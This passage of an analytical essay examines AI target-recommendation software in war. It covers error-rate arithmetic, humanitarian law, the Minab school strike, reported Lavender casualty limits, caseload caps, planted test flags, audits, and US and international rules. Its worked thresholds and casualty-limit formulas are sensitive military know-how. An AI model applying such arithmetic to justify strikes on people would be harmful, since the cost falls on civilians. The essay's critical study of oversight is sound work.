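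This seems to be one of the best arguments for military machines, but an army has to choose to use the advantage. The drone that killed Zemari Ahmadi's family in Kabul also had no crew aboard, but its operators were in a hurry because they thought people at the airport were about to die.

A 2023 article in Just Security recommends that armies use the time saved by AI targeting software for tactical pauses and more careful review of targets. According to the article, Israel instead used the saved time in Gaza to carry out more strikes, attacking roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in its earlier wars there.

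### Where the arithmetic stops helping

The ratio of four to one was invented, and nobody can look up the real one. The harm from a miss varies, because most fighters whom an army lets go will probably not kill anyone that week. If one in fifty would go on to kill five people, a miss leads to an average of 0.1 deaths, and if a wrongful strike kills one person, the bar for a strike is about 91%. But if the suspect may be about to organise a massacre of a hundred people, the same arithmetic gives a bar of 1%, which would allow the killing of someone who is almost certainly innocent.

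The people who choose the ratio also don't bear the harm from both kinds of error. Misses mostly harm the army's own soldiers and citizens, while false positives harm civilians in another country, who have no vote and often no way to complain. An army that chooses its own ratio will be tempted to give wrongful strikes little weight. One test of a proposed bar is whether the same officers would accept it if the town were in their own country.

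Some objections remain even if everyone agrees on how bad each kind of error is. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Many would also object to killing someone who is probably a civilian, even if doing so could be expected to save more lives. Another objection concerns where the probability comes from. If 85 of the 100 men in a building are fighters, each man has an 85% chance of being one, which is above the 80% threshold, but all anyone knows about any particular man is that he is in the building. He could fairly demand that someone look for evidence about him.

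All evidence generalises to some extent. An intercepted phone call counts against a man only because most people who talk like that are fighters. But the objection explains why passing the cost test isn't enough. The test is more useful for ruling strikes out, since a commander who accepts a ratio of four to one can't defend acting on flags that are right 15% of the time.

### Doubt, precautions and proportionality in law

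International humanitarian law answers these questions without using a ratio. Many of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified it, but customary law, which binds every state, contains much the same core rules.

The principle of distinction allows armies to aim attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the treaty requires an army to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or home isn't in military use.

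States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of protection. Britain ratified the treaty with a statement that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual used to deny that customary law included this presumption, but since 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A flag that is right 15% of the time would leave substantial doubt by any definition, so the unit couldn't lawfully strike on the flag alone.

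The law also requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew with one minute is required to check less than a staff with a month. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that the duty to verify applies at all stages, and that precautions which don't depend on the human operator are possible and sometimes necessary. That seems right, since an operator can do little at the last moment to correct bad data that someone else fed into the system.

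Proportionality applies to the harm still expected after these precautions. It prohibits an attack on a legitimate target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. It can't justify aiming at a civilian, however important the attacker thinks the result would be.

None of these rules sets a permitted error rate. They apply to one attack at a time, and lawyers ask what a reasonable commander could have believed from the information available then. An error rate describes a long series of attacks. If 5% of an army's strikes hit the wrong people, those strikes may all have been honest mistakes after careful checks, or they may include a few that no reasonable officer would have ordered. Circumstances also vary too much between a desert and a city for one rate to suit both. Commanders could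 also treat a permitted rate of 5% as advance permission for one wrongful strike in twenty.

But a measured error rate can still matter in a legal argument. A commander who has read a test report showing that 85% of the flags are wrong can't reasonably believe that a flag alone identifies a fighter. This gives armies a perverse incentive not to run the test. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets ought to include testing the tool that flags them, because such testing is plainly feasible.

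### Certainty standards and permitted deaths

Armies need instructions that a tired officer can follow, so they turn the law into standards of certainty and sometimes numbers. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt before a drone strike outside a war zone. In war zones, American forces have generally had to identify targets with "reasonable certainty". Neither phrase has an official percentage. If near certainty means 95%, the standard implies that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a miss.

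Specific numbers are more common in rules about harm to bystanders. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and all were approved, so the threshold determined who had to approve a strike but doesn't appear to have prevented any.

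The civilian casualty limits reported for Gaza are unusual because they applied to strikes on low-ranking fighters. +972 Magazine's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant marked by Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times later reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army says it assesses proportionality separately for each strike and doesn't attack when the expected harm would be excessive.

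According to Just Security, Israeli officials acknowledged anonymously that the army was hitting targets it wouldn't previously have considered worth the risk to civilians. At the end of 2023, Israel estimated that it was killing two civilians for every militant, a ratio a spokesman called "tremendously positive". The ratio combines people whom the army mistook for fighters with people who died beside real ones, so it isn't an error rate. It also isn't a limit on permitted civilian deaths, and it is far below 15.

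Mistakes of identity and permitted deaths can be put into one formula. If a flagged man is a real target with probability p, and a strike on him kills k bystanders:

civilians killed per real target = (k + 1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose every strike killed the full 15 civilians allowed. With a list that was 90% right, as Lavender's reportedly was, the army would kill about 17 civilians per militant. With a perfect list, it would still kill 15. Lowering the limit to 5 and keeping the imperfect list would reduce the number to about 6. So if the reported limits are accurate, they probably put more civilians at risk than Lavender's mistakes did. Real strikes may have killed far fewer civilians than the limit allowed, but the conclusion holds as long as the number killed per strike was much above zero.

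The accuracy of identification matters more when it is low. If the invented unit struck all 585 flagged people and each strike killed 15 bystanders, it would kill about 103 civilians for every actual target. An officer who accepts 15 bystander deaths to kill a fighter presumably assumes that the person targeted is a fighter. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected military advantage is half as large, and a limit set in good faith at 15 should fall to seven or eight.

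### The legal findings on Minab

The strike on the school in Minab shows how lawyers judge a single wrong target. A week after the strike, before anyone had accepted responsibility, Human Rights Watch (2026) called it unlawful and asked for a war-crimes investigation. After reports that American officers had relied on outdated data, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the United States hadn't taken all feasible precautions. Sarah Yager, the organisation's Washington director, said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

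A violation of the laws of war becomes a war crime only if it is serious and someone committed it deliberately or recklessly, not just carelessly. Human Rights Watch explains that a commander may be reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing prohibited harm.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to the Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the United States hadn't updated its database or confirmed that the building was a military objective, which the mission thought "went beyond mere negligence". It concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The murals, signs and playground had been publicly visible before the strike.

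Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* adds that the mission found breaches of distinction and precaution, and took the repeated hits as evidence that the school was the intended point of impact. The hits show that the missiles didn't stray, but not that anyone knew the building was a school, because planners who thought it belonged to the navy would have aimed at it just as deliberately. The mission also based its finding of recklessness on statements in which President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. Such statements may explain why checking got worse, but they are weaker evidence than something a planner knew about this building.

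Some lawyers were not persuaded by the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects its reasoning on war crimes, although the author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026) summarises the finding on Minab as a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

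The outcome of the dispute probably depends on who knew what. If officials saw repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and ignored them, as CNN's sources claim, there is a strong case that they were reckless. If the only sign of trouble was a remark from 2019 in a tool that nobody on the targeting staff could see, the failure looks more like negligence, which can still breach the duty to take precautions. The mission didn't have the Pentagon's findings, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would use. The White House dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

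Even if the United States could show that the other 999 of its first 1,000 targets were correct, investigators would still ask whether it had done everything feasible to verify this one. A low error rate might support a claim that the system was reasonable to use, but it wouldn't show whether this target had been verified as far as was feasible.

### Letting the better decider decide

If a classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds on the same cases, the simplest position is that it should replace the people. In the invented example, replacing them would prevent 495 civilians from being wrongly flagged and catch ten more targets. Anyone who still prefers the hurried people has to justify the wrong flags to those civilians by explaining why it matters so much who makes the decision.

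Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends a version of this view for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives and then see a white van. He argues that if clues such as the van's route and timing are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too. If the situation is too new for a model, he thinks a stressed soldier is unlikely to do better. He wants institutions to settle the balance between misses and false alarms in advance, and to have people watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. He considers last-minute overrides of single decisions the least reliable safeguard.

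This is persuasive where the reviewer has no time and no more information than the machine has. It is weaker where the reviewer can check other sources, as someone with an internet connection could have done for Minab. The argument about new situations is also open to doubt, because a soldier who has never seen a wedding convoy like this one may still know what a wedding is and hold fire, while a model may give a confident wrong answer. That difference can be tested, and it may well shrink as models improve.

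Pressure can also affect a balance that is set in advance, as the reported changes to Lavender's threshold suggest. The people who choose the settings can be as hurried or angry as the soldier at the checkpoint. Still, an inspector can find a written threshold later, while a soldier's fear usually leaves no record.

The position also depends on two conditions that its defenders sometimes leave out. First, the classifier must handle the same cases as the people did, or it may make more errors in total despite its lower error rate. Second, the better decider must be good enough to act at all, and neither the invented people nor the invented classifier meets the 80% bar for that.

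### Keeping the decision with a person

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours in, the evidence from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team was consistent, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

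Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions, but should never have made the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors. But he believes only a person can judge whether a child crouching at the side of a ruined street is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

This is a prediction about what machines can do, so it can be tested. His own story fits it poorly, because good soldiers with several sources of information made the same kind of mistake he fears from a computer. This part of his argument would fail if a classifier distinguished such children from bombers more reliably than soldiers did, on realistic cases and under the same pressure.

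Another argument for human judgment doesn't depend on error rates. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify it. On this view, a person's death should result from someone's deliberate choice, and someone should have to answer for it, as Ramos did.

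If people would kill 990 civilians where a machine would kill 495, following that principle would mean 495 more deaths, and the people who would die might reasonably prefer the machine. The principle also rules out many decisions people now make, which may be more than its supporters intend. An analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds hasn't deliberated in any serious sense, and a terrified soldier may not have either.

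Responsibility is a better reason to keep people involved, though it doesn't determine where in the process they should be. Santoro replies that responsibility can extend to the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to them. But when responsibility extends to forty people, each can blame the others. Requiring one named officer to answer for a classifier's use would probably improve accountability more than having a hurried person approve every flag.

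### Judging the total harm

Both of these positions concern who makes each decision. Shany and Shereshevsky start from the total across all decisions, and worry that an army with far more lawful targets will lose its old restraint. Shereshevsky describes one response, which is to tighten proportionality for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets.

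A fixed threshold would remove much of the discretion that lets one army call 15 deaths proportionate where another would refuse to risk two. Shereshevsky admits that a high-value target would be hard to define. The rule could also reward a defender for hiding among civilians, since a fighter who lived in a crowded building would be immune to machine-assisted attack.

However, a limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the total. If an army that struck 100 targets with up to 15 civilian deaths allowed for each now strikes 1,000 with up to three allowed for each, the permitted total rises from 1,500 to 3,000. A limit on the number of low-value targets would do more to control the total, and so would a limit on expected civilian deaths over a whole campaign. But a campaign limit might stop an army from making a justified strike late in a war because it had wasted its allowance earlier.

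The best defence of a stricter rule for machine-assisted strikes is that software makes the extra strikes possible. The rule also seems odd at first, because a fighter's neighbours are in equal danger whether a person or a program found him. An army could try to evade it by claiming that an analyst had found the target first, which would be hard to disprove where software is used on nearly every target.

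A stricter proportionality threshold would not prevent strikes based on mistaken identity. Planners who believe that a school is a naval building will expect few or no civilian deaths, so the strike will pass any threshold. The proposal complements verification but can't replace it.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Several surveys have found that people want fewer errors from machines than from people. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Have Lower Acceptable Error Rates than Humans?*, Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) surveyed radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital where a program for assessing knee arthritis had just misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people would tolerate self-driving cars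 only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

But the preference isn't universal. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of loan defaults, reoffending, job performance and health behaviour. The survey found no consistent difference between the errors people would accept from algorithms and from human experts. Most people expected algorithms to make fewer errors than they really do, and wanted fewer still. Their answers also varied with their circumstances, such as unemployment, which suggests that people judge errors partly by how the errors might affect them.

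That last finding makes it hard to apply any of this to war. Patients and motorists may suffer from the errors they are asked about, but a survey of voters in a country that uses targeting software would mostly reach people the software will never flag.

Holding machines to a higher standard than people can do harm by delaying machines that already make fewer mistakes. Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled the introduction of self-driving cars in a RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*, and found that allowing the cars when they were only slightly safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Likewise, if the invented unit rejects a classifier with a 5% false positive rate and waits for one with 2%, its hurried people will meanwhile wrongly flag twice as many civilians as the rejected classifier would have.

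That calculation assumes a fixed caseload. This is roughly true of self-driving cars, since most of their trips would replace trips that people already make. But if an army will use its classifier on ten times as many harmless people, the classifier's false positive rate must be a tenth of the analysts' to break even, or 1% in the example. Holding the classifier to this stricter standard involves no prejudice against machines, and how strict it should be depends on how much the army expects to expand the search.

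Even if the caseload stays the same, there are also reasons to require the classifier to beat human analysts by some margin. Tests may overstate its accuracy, and the same fault can recur in every unit before anyone notices. The feeling that a machine's mistake is worse is a weaker reason for a stricter standard, because a mother whose son dies loses as much whether an analyst or a program misread the photograph.

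## Setting limits on use and auditing the results

Even a classifier that meets a strict standard will harm many people if an army uses it on enough cases. The army can prevent this by deciding how many wrongful actions it will tolerate and ceasing to use the classifier before it is likely to exceed that number. It then has to keep checking the error rates it used to calculate when to stop, because they can change without anyone noticing.

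### Turning tolerated errors into a caseload cap

Suppose the invented unit searches the homes of people whose flags its reviewers approve, and its headquarters will tolerate 50 wrongful searches a month. (Strikes would need a far higher standard, since most approved flags in the example are still wrong.) A civilian suffers a wrongful search if the classifier flags him and the reviewers let the flag through. The caseload that produces the tolerated number of errors on average is:

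cap = tolerated false positives ÷ [(1 − base rate) × false positive rate × share of false flags that reviewers let through]

The base rate is 1% and the false positive rate is 5%. If reviewers reject 60% of false flags, they let 40% through, so the cap is 50 ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 × 0.40), or about 2,525 cases. The unit could examine about a quarter of its 10,000 people each month.

| Classifier and reviewers | Cap |
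|---|---|
| Original classifier, no review | about 1,010 |
| Original classifier, reviewers reject 60% of false flags | about 2,525 |
| Better classifier (3% false positive rate), reviewers still reject 60% | about 4,210 |
| Better classifier, reviewers relax and reject 20% | about 2,100 |
| Original classifier at the high threshold (1%), reviewers reject 60% | about 12,630 |

If the reviewers relax after the unit buys the better classifier, the unit has to examine fewer people than before. The last row may be too generous, because the civilians still flagged at a high threshold probably look most like targets, so reviewers may reject fewer of those flags.

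The base rate hardly affects the cap, but it greatly affects whether the searches are worthwhile. At a base rate of 1%, the unit would find about 18 targets for its 50 wrongful searches. At 0.2%, it could examine almost as many people but would find only about four.

A caseload of 2,525 produces 50 wrongful searches on average, so the unit would exceed 50 in nearly half of all months. To stay within 50 in 95% of months, it would have to aim for an average of 40, which lowers the cap to about 2,000 even if errors are independent. Uncertainty about the error rates affects the cap more. If the unit's tests put the false positive rate between 4% and 7%, and planted flags show that reviewers reject between 45% and 74% of false ones, the cap could be from about 1,300 to 4,900. A cautious headquarters would start near 1,300 and raise the cap as the evidence improved.

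Reviewers' time also limits the caseload. Six reviewers who spend ten minutes on each flag can handle 288 flags in an eight-hour shift, about as many as the classifier produces from 4,900 cases. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is true only if the army makes one decision at a time. Thirty teams working in parallel would have 43 minutes each, so the number of qualified reviewers matters as much as the tempo.

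Someone has to be responsible for the total number of errors across units. If twenty units each get a cap of 50 errors, their army has tolerated 1,000. A commander who can raise his own cap will probably do so when the fighting gets worse. He may have good reasons, because a cap of 2,525 people examined leaves about 75 of the example's 100 targets unexamined. The unit could miss fewer targets by examining the most suspicious people first, but the civilians among them would also be harder to clear, so it would have to measure the false positive rate again.

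### A first judgment before the advice

Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the classifier's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they got an AI's advice, with 199 participants who chose ingredients for healthier meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that an army would hear complaints about this safeguard even if it worked.

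Committing to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read images with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the cases, so this step may add little time.

Reviewers in the invented unit see only flagged people, so they know the classifier's verdict before they open a file. To hide the verdict, the unit would have to mix in people the classifier didn't flag. Adding one unflagged person for every flagged one would double the review time for the original list from 97.5 hours to 195, though the extra reading might also turn up some targets the classifier missed.

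### A second reader

Suppose a second reviewer checks every flag that the first approves. The first reviewer approves 270 of the 585 flags (72 on targets and 198 on civilians), so the second review takes another 45 hours. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes errors independently of the first, 79 civilians stay on the list instead of 198, but about 14 more targets drop off it.

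Two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose a fifth of the false flags rest on evidence that would mislead any reviewer, such as a phone that once belonged to a fighter. Two reviewers who each let through 40% of false flags would then leave about 124 civilians on the list. The second reviewer also knows that a colleague has already approved every file, unless the unit mixes in some that the colleague rejected.

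The effect of a second reader depends on what happens when the readers disagree. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms*, a review by Dinnes and colleagues (2001), found that a second reader detected 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women. More women were called back for tests if either reader could recall them, but fewer were if the readers settled disagreements by discussion or sent them to a third person. Similarly, if an army strikes when either of two analysts approves, adding the second analyst weakens its review.

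Software can do some of the second reading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always uses the military's No Strike List of protected sites, but the user chooses the search radius, the other data sources and the number of checks. The list can be out of date, as the database entry for the Minab school was, so the tool also needs sources such as recent photographs or reports from aid workers.

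Strict checking can be very slow. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that in 2015 some targets in Syria took over 45 days to approve because the rules demanded complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. He also said that restrictive rules had once made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Houston Cantwell, another retired Air Force general, described a case where waiting did little harm. Fighters were shooting at a convoy from buildings in an Afghan town. His F-16s didn't bomb the buildings, and a more suitable aircraft destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. These examples don't show how much harm delay does on average, so an army should record what happens to the targets it waits on.

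### Planted test cases

Airports have used planted cases for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag it see a message that it was a test, and those who miss it are also notified. This gives them practice and feedback on weapons and bombs they may otherwise never see in their careers. Supervisors get a detection rate measured during ordinary work.

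But the images test only whether a screener can read an X-ray. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers smuggled mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, screeners patted down a man after an alarm and missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Likewise, an army that plants false flags in its reviewers' queue does not learn whether a launch crew would act on a refusal.

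The caseload cap also makes planted cases harder to use. The classifier flags only about 148 of 2,525 cases, so planting 50 test cases would add a third to the reviewers' work. If one file in twenty were a test, the unit would need seven months to collect 50 results. Several units could pool their results if they worked under similar conditions.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the fake flags if, for instance, every invented person has an unusually short phone history. Copies of false flags that actually occurred in earlier months would be harder to spot. The unit should plant correct flags as well, because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also test the mechanism that withdraws the planted flags.

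### Random audits

An audit takes a random sample of finished decisions and checks them against evidence that the reviewers didn't have. Khan and Gopal (2017) did something similar for *The Uncounted* in The New York Times Magazine, visiting the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They chose a few areas rather than sampling the whole war, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere, but an error in sampling is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

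The work took them 18 months. An army with access to its own records could be much faster, but auditors would still need to interview witnesses and count any site they couldn't reach as unknown.

Auditing misses takes a lot of time. Auditors would have to check about 2,400 of the example's 9,415 unflagged people at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten targets among them. At ten minutes each, that would take 400 hours. If auditors sample more heavily just below the threshold, they have to weight the results to correct for it.

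### Reasons for refusal and rules for stopping

If reviewers record why they refuse a flag, the unit can find faults that are not apparent from individual refusals. Engineers who read sixty notes that a phone had changed hands would know what to fix. At a minute each, the 315 refusals in the example would take a little over five hours to explain.

However, if only refusals need a reason, they take more work than approvals, which is the imbalance Talbert warned about. Requiring reasons for both would remove that imbalance but take almost ten hours. People can also become less careful about their reasons when they have to give them too often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. A doctor who must explain dozens of overrides a day may just pick the first reason on the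 menu.

Rules for suspension should specify in advance which results require stopping the classifier, who stops it and what would justify restarting it. In April 2020, a hospital at the University of Michigan switched off software that predicted sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. Staff could see those alerts, so the problem was easier to notice than a wrongful strike in a distant town would be.

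The trigger for suspension has to allow for errors that nobody confirms. If inquiries confirm one wrongful search in ten, a unit with a limit of 50 wrongful searches should stop after five confirmed ones. If it waits for 50 confirmed errors, it will have made about 500. With numbers as small as five, chance will sometimes cause an unnecessary suspension.

Suspending the classifier can also do harm if people have to take over. In the example they would flag twice as many civilians on the same cases, so the unit should usually pause searches rather than return to unaided judgment. An army that had replaced two thousand targeting staff with twenty people and Maven could hardly go back at short notice, and its commanders would have a strong reason to decide that the trigger for suspension had been set too low. British police chiefs reversed a stricter facial recognition threshold within weeks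 when their forces complained. Someone who doesn't need the classifier's output should therefore have the power to restart it.

### What the rules require

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive also requires testing, limits on where a weapon operates and a way to stop it. Testing can reduce errors per decision, and limiting the area reduces the number of cases, but the directive sets no maximum for either kind of error.

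The directive also doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a mistaken belief that these systems preserve human judgment because a person gives the final approval. They want the directive to require an accountable individual for each engagement, readable logs and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. Without a cap on the number of targets, the last requirement could quickly become impossible to meet. With four stages and ten minutes per review, 1,000 targets a day would need about 83 eight-hour shifts of reviewers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the targeting software itself as a weapon system.

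In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No new version seems to have been published by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that a rapid revision could compress testing or curtail human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Kahn, is less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons but would like Congress to put the human role into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would do this, although it borrows the directive's flexible wording.

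The Pentagon's plans may leave less time for review. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine also expanded its guidance on civilian harm. If software starts to initiate actions, a reviewer who does nothing will no longer prevent a strike, so lapses of attention will cause false positives as well as misses.

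The broadest document outside the Pentagon is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems and calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and does not limit how often an army may use a system that has passed its tests.

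On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, but governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Earlier drafts cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so they would not cover software whose recommendations a person approves. The talks have also produced proposals to limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. The limit on scale would be the closest to a caseload cap, if negotiators keep it in the final text and someone specifies a number.

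Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias most directly. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard that output or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. An on-screen warning might satisfy the awareness requirement without helping anyone catch a mistaken flag, so planting test cases would be a better way to check whether oversight works.

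The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

| Rule | Military decision-support systems | Errors per decision | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Reduced through testing, no maximum | Limited area of use, no maximum |
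| Political Declaration | Covered, but not binding | Reduced through testing and training, no maximum | No limit |
| Draft UN text | Probably not covered if a person approves each target | Reduced through human control, no maximum | Possible limits on scale, no number yet |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Excluded | Reduced through human oversight, no maximum | No limit |

### Whether the Pentagon can count its errors

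Someone has to check that a cap is being followed, and the Pentagon has been losing the means to do so. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the department's plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for completing 11 objectives and 133 actions by the end of September 2025. By February 2025, seven objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete. Officials then proposed large cuts, and many offices stopped work before the defense secretary announced a decision. None of the objectives was complete by the deadline.

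The most serious loss for counting errors was a database that would have recorded incidents of civilian harm in a standard form. It was due to start on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped paying for it. User tests had also found the platform unusable. Even a working version would have recorded mainly reported harm, including false positives. It would have lacked the correct decisions to hold fire, which are also needed to calculate an error rate.

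The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, hadn't standardised how much confidence a commander needs to identify a target. If one command strikes at 70% confidence and another waits for 95%, the same classifier will cause different numbers of errors in each, and nobody can derive a common cap. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terminology. That may be a fair reading of its assignment, but commands still lack a common confidence standard.

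The military also did not set minimum standards for assessing reports of civilian harm, such as a list of questions that every assessment must answer. The steering committee relied heavily on offices to report their own progress, and a policy official admitted that the data in its tracking tool were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff says it verified the reports, but officials refused to let the inspector general use the tool or observe a meeting, which greatly limited what an audit could establish.

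Just Security notes concerns about the inspector general's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous one. Those concerns would be more troubling if the report had been favourable to the Pentagon. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the department was already obeying the law and needed no new compliance plan. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

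Senior officers had opposed the cuts. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* quotes a Central Command memo that warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification", and reports that the Pentagon may partly revive the programme. The warning is credible, but the records are not enough to tell how much the risk rose. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended measuring whether the plan reduced harm, but the Pentagon declined.

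Some Pentagon AI projects have a similar weakness. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But the office that promotes the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

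The Pentagon still publishes an annual count of civilian deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* reports that all 153 deaths confirmed for 2025 came from three strikes in Yemen. The military relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses. It was still assessing 15 other incidents. The count leaves out everyone killed in strikes on suspected drug boats. Airwars put the civilian toll of the Yemen campaign at at least 258. In May 2026, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of civilian harm there, according to The Intercept (2026).

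These figures count deaths, including those of bystanders, so they can't be converted into a classifier's false positives, but they give some idea of how incomplete a count can be. If Airwars is right about Yemen, the Pentagon has confirmed no more than about 59% of the deaths. A unit whose records were equally incomplete would have carried out about 84 wrongful searches by the time it counted 50.
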